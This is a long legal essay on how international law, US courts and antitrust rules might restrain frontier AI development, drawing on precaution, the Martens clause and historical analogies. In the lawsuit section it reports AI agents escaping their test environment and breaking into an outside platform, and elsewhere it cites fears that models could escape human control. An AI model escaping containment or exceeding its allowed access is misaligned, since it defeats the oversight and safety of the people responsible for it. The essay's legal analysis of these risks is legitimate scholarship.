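Other courts have treated precaution as a duty to act. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring companies to explore the deep seabed must take precautions wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that a state that disregarded them would fail in its due diligence. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle when it ruled against Romania, which had failed to assess the dangers of a gold-processing plant properly or to inform the people living nearby.

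The most demanding reading reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to carry on a dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. This would reverse the Lotus presumption. The UN General Assembly took this approach in its non-binding World Charter for Nature of 1982. A 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic did something similar for states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea. When New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests in 1995, Judge Christopher Weeramantry defended reversing the burden, arguing that the state causing the danger usually holds most of the information about it. But the world court declined to shift the burden in the pulp mill case, and Druzin and colleagues accept that this reading lacks sufficient international support.

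Courts have not settled whether the precautionary principle is customary law. The seabed tribunal saw only a "trend" in that direction, and a World Trade Organization panel on genetically modified crops observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as custom. In the 2025 climate opinion, the judges used precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules. This may be the best route for people who want restraint, because the duty to prevent harm is undoubtedly custom. If a careful government would take plausible but unproven dangers seriously, precaution is part of that duty and does not have to be custom itself.

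### The Martens clause and autonomous weapons

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The great powers wanted to be free to punish them, but Belgium and other small countries, which expected to be occupied, objected. Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, ended the deadlock with a declaration that, until states wrote a fuller code, people would remain protected by custom, the laws of humanity and the "requirements of the public conscience".

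Lawyers still disagree about how much the clause does. In the hearings on nuclear weapons, Britain argued that the clause only stops people from inferring that whatever a treaty omits is lawful, and that anyone who calls a weapon unlawful must still find a customary rule against it. Russia said that later treaties had completed the code of the laws of war and made the clause redundant. Judge Shahabuddeen thought that considerations of humanity could have legal force of their own. Even the British reading is useful because it stops a government at war from treating a treaty's silence about a weapon as permission. But campaigners who want the clause itself to forbid something need Shahabuddeen's reading.

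Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons violate both parts of the Martens Clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They said that a machine cannot feel compassion or respect for the person it kills, and that most of the public finds such weapons repugnant. In a poll of 28 countries published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed them. It is hard to say how much a poll proves about the "public conscience" in a legal sense, since judges have never said how to measure it, and people's opinions may change once their own army depends on such weapons.

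Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose preamble repeats the Martens clause. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On the third day, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act without delay so that people keep real control over when force is used. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law governs the technology, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

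The convention works by consensus, so each of its 128 members has a veto. Magnus Løvold, who plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text changed over the last night. The majority gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference closed on 21 November with a decision that a group of experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding.

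One dispute in Geneva was over whether there is a gap at all. Under some drafts, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". If the treaty's supporters insist on new rules, they seem to concede that autonomous weapons are lawful today, but if they accept that the instrument only codifies existing rules, they lend support to Russia's claim that the law is already adequate. The Martens clause is supposed to spare them this choice by protecting people until new rules are adopted. But because nobody can say exactly what it forbids, it puts little pressure on an army that wants to use the weapons before 2028.

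### A training run that its makers call dangerous

Suppose a company in the United States is about to train a model that its own executives say could escape human control or help terrorists build a biological weapon, and Canada objects. No treaty forbids the training. Canada's best argument is the duty it was held to in the Trail Smelter case.

Canada would first have to show a risk of significant harm. Under the International Law Commission's definition, a small chance of a disastrous epidemic is enough, and an epidemic is a physical consequence, as the definition requires. The company's own warnings would be good evidence of the risk. They would also make it difficult for Washington to claim ignorance, as Albania did about the mines. If the American government had required an independent assessment, set security standards for the model's weights and warned its neighbours about serious incidents,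 it would probably have met the standard of diligence. If it had left everything to the company, Canada would have a fairly strong case.

Canada would find it much harder to have the training stopped. Under the Commission's articles, a government may proceed if consultations fail. Canada could reply that reasonable care must rule out an activity when no available safeguard would make much difference, which seems right in principle. But judges would have to be confident about the technology before accepting this argument, and the United States would present its own experts.

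The precautionary principle would then become important. The American government would say that scientists disagree about whether a model could escape control. If precaution only gives governments a defence for regulating, it would not help Canada, because it would not oblige the American government to regulate. If precaution is a duty to act, as the seabed tribunal treated it, the disagreement would not excuse doing nothing. But the company would have to prove safety before training only if the burden of proof were reversed, and the world court has rejected that reversal.

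The Martens clause concerns war, so it could help Canada only if an armed force put the model into a weapon. The International Court of Justice relied on a similar peacetime principle, "elementary considerations of humanity", in ruling against Albania, but it held in 1966 that such considerations are not rules of law in themselves.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues make a stronger claim than Canada would need. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already give every state an international obligation to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

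Druzin and colleagues distinguish AI from technologies that scientists agree are dangerous, and from those that scientists accept may be dangerous without being able to say how likely the harm is. With AI, scientists disagree about whether the threat of extinction exists at all. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is meant for this kind of disagreement, and that the alarm of many leading researchers is enough to count as a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". They compare AI with climate change in 1991, when the science was less certain than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," speaking for small island states that could not wait for conclusive evidence.

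Druzin and colleagues next argue that precaution applies beyond environmental law. The Rio Declaration itself places human beings "at the centre of concerns", and states have since used precautionary rules for food safety, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. The European Union's courts have extended the principle to public health in general. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They cite the seabed opinion and the Romanian case to argue that it obliges governments to act, and a 2001 dispute between Ireland and Britain over a nuclear fuel plant to argue that it also obliges them to cooperate. In that dispute, the Law of the Sea tribunal ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks, citing "prudence and caution".

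Human rights law is relevant because many bodies hear complaints about the right to life, whereas a person worried about AI can seldom bring a claim under an environmental treaty before an international court. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids states to take life arbitrarily, which includes killing that is disproportionate to its aim. Druzin and colleagues argue that no aim, whether medical research or national defence, could justify developing a technology that caused human extinction.

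This part of the argument is weaker than it seems. Almost any activity looks disproportionate if one assumes it will end in extinction, but a government has to decide while the outcome is uncertain. The prohibition also binds only states, as the article concedes, and private companies build most frontier AI.

The obligation to protect life carries more weight, because it requires governments to control private actors. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant said in 2018 that the duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that states must take reasonable measures that don't impose disproportionate burdens on them. The European Court of Human Rights applied the same idea in 2004 to Turkey, where methane had exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993 and killed 39 people living beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities in writing. Druzin and colleagues add that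 precaution is an essential part of this duty when threats are grave and large-scale but uncertain.

A government that hears developers warn of catastrophe and does nothing is in roughly the position of the Turkish authorities, except that chemists understood methane much better than anyone understands advanced AI. The analogy supports a duty to investigate and set up some kind of supervision, but it doesn't determine how strict the supervision has to be. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing rules did not address the risk of extinction, but some governments have since begun to address it. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for the largest models covers loss of control, and a California law of the same year requires big developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those governments could say that they are meeting the obligation, and a court would probably hesitate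 to find their choices unreasonable.

### Objections to borrowing from environmental law

The duty to prevent harm developed mostly in disputes about pollution, and critics can fairly say that applying it to AI is just another analogy. The steamboat method shows that the analogy is reasonable. The rule exists because only the government on whose territory a smelter stands, and not its neighbours, can inspect or close it. The same is true of a data centre. The Albanian mines show that the reason for the rule was never purely environmental.

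Proof is a more serious difficulty for the argument for restraint on AI, which combines the duty not to harm other states with the precautionary principle. The duty covers a broad range of subjects, but the Trail Smelter arbitrators demanded clear and convincing proof of injury, which nobody can offer for a catastrophe that has not happened. Precaution requires less proof, but some scholars, such as Arie Trouwborst, have argued that in general international law it applies only to the environment, so it may not cover AI. Druzin and colleagues answer that states have already extended precaution to health and food. But states did so largely by negotiating treaties and regional law for each field, which might suggest that they did not think it applied automatically.

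Other critics accept that precaution could apply but think it would be harmful. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, since acting and not acting both carry risks. John McGinnis, an American law professor, applied this to AI. He argued that the benefits of progress are certain while scientists disagree about whether the dangers exist, and thought regulators should wait until they know more. Castro and McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that exaggerated fears would hold back growth and useful products.

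Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" in the Rio wording refers to the cheapest way of reaching a given level of safety, not to weighing that level against profits. They also cite Sunstein himself, who accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to McGinnis's advice to wait, but a weaker one for a government that sees a risk of catastrophe whether or not it restrains AI, for example because it expects a hostile rival to build the same system with fewer safeguards. The right to life can also support using AI as well as restraining it, since UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has urged states to use AI to prevent disease and protect life.

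The last objection is that almost no court could hear the claim. Most frontier AI comes from the United States and China. The United States does not let individuals complain to the committee that monitors the Covenant, and China signed the Covenant in 1998 but never ratified it. Two replies partly answer this objection. First, Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. In April 2024 that court ruled for an association of older Swiss women that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. But it rejected the individual complaints of four women because they had not shown that they were affected seriously enough, and it justified the association's standing by the special features of climate change. A group complaining about AI would have to persuade the judges to make another exception. Second, the world court held in its climate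 opinion that states owe some of these duties to the whole international community. A state can therefore invoke them without being specially injured, but it still needs a court with jurisdiction.

### Suing in American courts before harm occurs

National courts are open to more people. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from building more advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into an outside platform, which the company discovered only days later. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, explains that the plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies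 from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the complaint, and to bar AI from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on its own.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. To show that a practice is "unlawful", a plaintiff has to point to another law that the company is breaking. This is fairly easy when agents hack into websites but very hard when a company trains a model, since almost no law prohibits training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint also calls the conduct a public nuisance, a long-standing and flexible category that covers interference with a community's health or safety. The statute's word "unfair" gives judges more room than "unlawful" where no specific rule exists. However, the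 California Supreme Court held in 1999 that judges may not use it to condemn conduct the legislature has considered and allowed. The companies will probably cite the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires developers to disclose their safety plans but lets them keep building.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Amodei of Anthropic as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about twenty-five per cent. Such statements may show that the danger is foreseeable, but not that a judge has the power to halt an industry. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the case for this order is "considerably more difficult".

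Practising lawyers seem to share his caution. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that attorneys' answer, according to the headline, was "not so fast". This is probably mainly because American courts are wary of injuries that have not happened yet. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". These limits apply in federal courts, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court. California requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, but since 2023 an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it had to spend resources responding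 to the practice it is challenging.

The collider case hurts the nonprofits less than it seems to, because the collider's physicists had published reasons for thinking it safe, while AI developers publish warnings about their own products. American judges have also stopped dangerous projects before anyone was hurt. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an old coal mine at Wilsonville and remove the waste, because the judges found it highly probable that the waste would poison the water, though it had not yet done so. One of them, Howard Ryan, added that a court should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe, which is close to the precautionary principle. But even his approach requires a judge to estimate a probability, and engineers could predict how chemicals would leak through a collapsing mine with far more confidence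 than anyone can predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet.

Plaintiffs have a better chance when they ask a court to require a procedure that was skipped than when they ask for a ban. In the 1980s the activist Jeremy Rifkin persuaded federal judges to block the first outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria, which were meant to protect potato plants from frost. He won because the agency that approved the test had not properly done the environmental assessment that a statute required. After further review, the test went ahead in 1987. That statute binds federal agencies, not private companies, so it would not have helped against OpenAI. American law has no general equivalent that makes a company assess the risks of a model before training it.

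Florida has asked for something closer to Rifkin's remedy. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails set by a third party. He made the request in September 2026 as part of a wider lawsuit over harm to young users. A state suing in its own courts can show more easily than a private group that it is entitled to sue. The judge has not yet ruled, but according to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had put more safeguards in place.

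## What happened when earlier technologies arrived before the rules

Lawyers who argue about what the default should be when the law is silent usually reason from principle. They seldom look at what happened when people did something new before any rule clearly covered it, as with aircraft, satellites, deep seabed mining and gene-edited babies. Flying aircraft and putting satellites in orbit became lawful largely because people kept doing it. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and the first scientist to edit a baby's genes went to prison.

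### Aircraft and the ownership of the sky

For centuries, English and American lawyers repeated a Latin maxim that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the sky. Read literally, it meant that every aeroplane crossing a farm was trespassing. So when the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, a rule already existed. It suited overhanging roofs and branches, but nobody knew whether courts would apply it to aircraft.

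Pilots were flying before the law had settled who controlled the air above a country or above private land, and the US Post Office began carrying mail by air in 1918. After the bombing raids of the First World War, the Paris Convention of 1919 gave each state complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, so foreign military aircraft could enter only with permission. Congress asserted the same sovereignty for the United States in 1926, but it also gave the public a right to fly over private land above a minimum safe altitude.

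Thomas and Tinie Causby raised chickens on 2.8 acres beside a small airfield near Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 the army began using the field, and its bombers passed 67 feet above the family's house as they came in to land. The noise and lights frightened the chickens, and as many as ten a day died flying into the walls. The Causbys lost about 150 birds, gave up the business and sued the government.

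The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Causbys by five votes to two in *United States v. Causby* (1946). Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the old maxim that land ownership extends to the sky "has no place in the modern world", because it would expose the operator of every transcontinental flight to countless lawsuits. But he held that landowners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above them, since otherwise nobody could put up a building or plant a tree. If the government's flights are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land, the government has taken property and must pay for it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?*, the Causbys eventually received $1,435, including $375 for their chickens.

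Justice Hugo Black dissented because he thought the family had at most an ordinary claim for noise and glare, and that a constitutional ruling would restrict Congress just as air travel was about to expand. His worry was reasonable, but the ruling left Congress plenty of room to act, and aviation became one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country.

By 1946, a court could hardly have enforced the maxim that whoever owns land also owns the air above it, because airlines were already carrying passengers across the country. In United States v. Causby, Justice Douglas rejected it by appealing to "common sense" more than to precedent. Practice did not change the law alone, though, since Congress had legislated on air travel twenty years earlier. The Court never said how high a landowner's control extends, so a town would still have trouble deciding how low a delivery drone may fly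 over someone's garden.

### Satellites and the absence of protest

In the months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, US Air Force staff asked their lawyers whether a satellite would violate the sovereignty of the countries it passed over. Terrill, in a history of the Air Force's part in making space law, reports that the lawyers could not answer because nobody had launched a satellite and no treaty covered one.

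The obvious remedy was a treaty, and the American air-law professor John Cobb Cooper had been campaigning for one. In the spring of 1956 he proposed that everything more than 300 miles above the earth should be open to all. Air Force lawyers largely wanted the same freedom, but they opposed him because they feared that negotiators would copy the rules on airspace, under which military aircraft need permission to cross a border. In May Colonel Paul Norton signed a memorandum arguing that the practice of states would make a more realistic precedent than jurists' theories, especially while the United States could lead "the way in establishing the precedent". Major Hamilton DeSaussure, a former student of Cooper's, had drafted it. In June American diplomats told the UN's aviation agency that discussion was premature, and the agency shelved Cooper's proposal.

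President Eisenhower wanted satellites to photograph the Soviet Union, and he needed other governments to accept that a satellite may pass over their territory. In a study of this right of overpass, Lai describes how the administration put its first satellite into a civilian scientific programme so that nobody would object to it. The Americans expected this harmless launch to set the precedent for spy satellites.

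The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. When Air Force officers asked General Curtis LeMay whether to protest that it was crossing the United States, he replied, "We were going to orbit their country weren't we?" Neither the United States nor any other government protested. According to NASA's account, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower in the following days that the Russians had unintentionally done the Americans "a good turn". Soviet officials, who had claimed sovereignty over all the space above their country, briefly argued that Sputnik had not flown over other countries because those countries had passed underneath it.

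The governments Sputnik flew over could have objected, so their silence had some legal weight. Terrill considers it the first custom of space law. The custom became stronger as more satellites flew, despite an East German protest about American military satellites. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the United States did not claim that the plane had a right to be there. That August an American satellite brought back photographs of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on spying from orbit in 1962 but dropped the demand the next year, when it had its own spy satellites.

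The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and states turned it into the Outer Space Treaty, which came into force on 10 October 1967. The treaty lets all states explore and use space, but forbids them to claim the moon or any other part of space as territory, or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1976, nineteen years after the launch of Sputnik, a group of countries on the equator claimed the part of space directly above them where satellites stay over one spot on the ground, but other governments paid little attention.

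### Deep seabed mining and the moratorium of 1969

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, manganese and cobalt. In 1965 the American engineer John Mero published a book suggesting that companies could mine them fairly easily. Two years later Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that countries with the right technology might take the seabed for themselves. Governments therefore started to argue about the rules before any company began mining.

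The UN General Assembly (1969) declared that countries and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until states had set up an international regime. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and most other industrialised countries voted against it, as did Malta. Because the Assembly cannot legislate, opponents of the resolution denied that the moratorium had any legal force.

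A year later the UN General Assembly (1970) adopted a more careful text by 108 votes to none, with the Soviet bloc abstaining. The text called the seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and said that nobody should acquire rights there that were incompatible with the regime still to be established. It also acknowledged that the law of the high seas did not provide "substantive rules" for exploiting the seabed.

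Companies that hoped to mine the seabed argued that mining was one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing; that the seabed belonged to nobody, so whoever occupied it first could claim it; and that the Lotus presumption made mining lawful. Van Dyke and Yuen (1982), in *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom Of The High Seas"*, rejected all three arguments. They warned that relying on the Lotus presumption would turn disputes into "procedural jockeying" over who has to prove a rule. They regarded the resolutions as attempts to make law where none existed, rather than to change existing law.

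Even if the high seas were free, they were free to everybody, so a company that spent a billion dollars on a mining site could not keep out a rival. In 1974 the American firm Deepsea Ventures claimed exclusive rights to 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed and asked the State Department to protect the claim, but the Department refused to recognise it. A weak permission gave investors little to rely on. Mining consortia raised nodules in tests during the 1970s, but none started commercial production.

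The U.S. Congress said in *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose*, the opening of its 1980 seabed mining act, that in its legal opinion seabed mining was a freedom of the high seas. The act set up a licensing system for American companies but allowed no commercial mining before 1988, to give negotiators time to finish a treaty. It also disclaimed any American sovereignty over the mining sites.

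The treaty that followed in 1982, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on behalf of all states. The conference also gave priority in applying for sites to "pioneer investors", including companies and governments that had already spent heavily on exploration. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign. The convention came into force in 1994, after governments had rewritten the mining provisions to meet the objections of industrialised countries. About 170 parties have joined, but the United States has not.

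In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 act, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in international waters. The Seabed Authority had still not adopted rules for commercial mining. The US ocean agency, NOAA, has since certified the company's exploration application, which lets the application proceed but does not grant a licence. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency had not let the public see any of the relevant material, including studies of the likely effects. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that NOAA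 should decide on the licence and the mining permit by mid-December. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared an early step in June.

The Trump administration awarded exploration leases in November, but they cover 31.5 million acres of federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). They therefore don't test the dispute over the international seabed.

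Supporters of American licensing point out that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* adds that even if the treaty's mining provisions had become customary law, they would not apply to a state that had rejected them. This is a reasonable argument, but the United States voted for the 1970 declaration that nobody should acquire seabed rights incompatible with the international regime. Congress explained in 1980 that the government had expected a treaty to define the "common heritage" principle. That makes the vote less damaging to the supporters' case, but it does not explain why American companies may now mine outside the treaty that defined the principle.

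For more than fifty years, then, companies complied with the 1969 resolution. The resolution was probably only part of the reason, because metal prices fell, the equipment was expensive and mines on land supplied the same metals. Washington's renewed interest in critical minerals will show how much the legal objections restrain anyone.

### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because safer ways of preventing infection already existed.

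Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade doctors to manipulate the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and officials halted his work within days. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. By then a third edited baby had been born to another couple.

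The court convicted the men under an existing offence, treating patients without a medical licence. That offence covered the experiment only because the men had no licences. A licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing would have been much harder to convict.

China's legislature responded in December 2020 by amending the criminal law. The amendment, in force since 1 March 2021, punishes anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in serious circumstances, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The change took only about two years, largely because more than seventy countries already banned the practice, no industry depended on it and no government was defending it. The amendment could not undo the changes already made to three children's genes.

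### The four histories compared

| | First conduct | Who acted in the interim, and how | Default that prevailed | Date of the rule | Did it reverse what people had done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft over private land | Powered flight, 1903 | Pilots and the Post Office flew; Congress and the states legislated; landowners sued | Freedom to fly | Federal act 1926; *Causby* 1946 | No, but owners could claim compensation for very low flights |
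| Satellites over other countries | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union and the United States launched; hardly any government protested; the UN adopted principles in 1963 | Freedom to orbit | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No |
| Deep seabed mining | Tests in the 1970s; no commercial mining yet | The UN called a moratorium in 1969; the United States passed a licensing law in 1980 | Restraint in practice, with the law in dispute | Convention of 1982, in force 1994, which the United States has not joined | There was little to reverse, and early explorers received priority |
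| Heritable gene editing | Births announced in November 2018 | Officials stopped the work; a court applied a medical licensing offence | Restraint | Criminal amendment adopted in 2020, in force 2021 | It banned repetition but could not undo the edits |

How long a technology goes without a rule depends heavily on the starting date and on what counts as a rule. Counting from the first airplane flight in 1903, it took sixteen years to reach the Paris Convention, twenty-three to reach the federal act and forty-three to reach *Causby*. Counting from the first balloon flights in 1783 adds 120 years to each. The rule on seabed mining came before the industry, but the country most interested in mining does not accept it.

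Four cases cannot show how often the law's silence turns into permission. People remember these cases because they led to famous disputes, while technologies that caused no trouble or were quietly abandoned rarely get into law books. It is also hard to separate the effect of a default from the interests behind it. Satellites might have met much more opposition if only one superpower had wanted them, and seabed mining might already be under way if nickel had been scarce.

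The cases of the seabed and the edited babies show that silence in the law does not always become permission. The rules for aircraft and satellites mostly accepted what pilots and governments were already doing, which is a reason to doubt that it is safe to let people go ahead and rely on legislators to correct mistakes later. Reversals do happen, as when treaties overturned the collision rule of the Lotus case, but no industry or army depended on prosecuting foreign ships' officers. Nuclear disarmament has gone much more slowly, and armies did depend on those weapons.

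Legislators seem to find it easier to ban activities that nobody has started. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty left existing satellites alone, but it banned nuclear weapons in orbit and territorial claims to the moon before any state had tried either. If this is right, how much people have already invested in an activity may matter more than how quickly legislators work.

### Where frontier AI differs

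In 1957 only two governments were close to launching a satellite, so they could settle much of the law by tolerating each other's satellites. Private companies build most frontier AI, and a tacit understanding between the United States and China would not bind them unless each government regulated its own firms. The Outer Space Treaty addresses this problem by making states responsible for what their companies do in space and requiring states to authorise and supervise those activities. No general treaty does the same for AI.

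The seabed also stayed unmined partly because companies did not want to invest without secure rights to a site. An AI developer does not need such rights, because it can protect a model by keeping the weights secret, and a rival that trains a similar model does not use up the first one. Legal uncertainty therefore discourages investment in AI much less than it did in seabed mining, although the risk of lawsuits may have some effect.

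Rapid change makes it harder to decide when to write a rule. The bombers that flew over the Causbys were faster and louder than the aircraft of 1926, but a minimum altitude still made sense for them. A rule that names a particular AI capability or model size may be out of date within a year or two. This gives some support to the Air Force's argument that lawyers should wait for experience before writing rules. But Norton wanted to wait because the United States was ahead and expected to set the precedent. A leading AI company has the same reason to call regulation premature.

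The largest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is how easily AI models can be copied. Regulators can ground an aircraft, and China could stop a small team that depended on a fertility clinic. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and no government can recall every copy. A published model is in this way like the edited genes, which the Chinese legislature could not remove from the children. Training the most capable models is easier to control because it still requires large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. A late rule on training could therefore still affect the next model, but a late rule against publishing weights would not affect models already published.

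## Who can act before the legislature does

Before any legislature had written a rule, military lawyers shaped the law on satellites and a Shenzhen court punished the first gene editing of babies. Frontier AI has similar stopgaps. Courts extend old rules by analogy, and Anthropic tried to limit surveillance through a contract term until the Department of War blacklisted the company. Antitrust agencies, a state office in Utah, the European Commission and AI developers can also act, with widely differing authority, speed and knowledge.

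| Who acts | Source of authority | Speed | Knowledge of AI | Current case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust agencies | Statutes they enforce but courts interpret | Days to months | Limited; their expertise is in competition | Whether AI companies may agree to slow down |
| Utah's AI policy office | A 2024 state law that lets it set rules aside | Months | Grows with each trial | AI that prescribes acne treatments |
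| European Commission | The EU AI Act | About a year for major guidance | Considerable; it can demand information from companies | Models used only inside the company |
| AI developers | Control of the model | Almost immediate | The most of anyone | Published rules for Claude and ChatGPT |

### Whether AI companies may agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down together and focus on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani 2026). Amodei acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle, and he wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver. Altman said safety work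 need not wait for a waiver.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The statute doesn't mention agreements to slow a product's development for safety reasons, but the phrase "restraint of trade" is vague and could easily cover one.

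Two old cases give the companies reason to worry. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American car makers for conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust fumes, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow anyone to defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Companies defending an AI slowdown would need a very similar argument. The car makers' case is less threatening, because they were accused of holding back a safety device.

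On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California for a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI progress, which makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. The companies can therefore ask together for a compulsory slowdown, but may not be free to arrange a voluntary one. The alleged agreement is probably the weakest part of the lawsuit, because several executives praising the same essay on the same day does not necessarily mean they agreed to anything.

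The uncertainty already affects less ambitious cooperation. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers feel unable to let researchers contact other labs directly about security. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes similar worries and argues that cooperation could prevent a race to the bottom. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about attempts to copy their models by imitating their outputs, but the International Center for Law & Economics notes that they were unsure how much they could legally share.

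Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for AI, and senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Regulators can move faster. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests.

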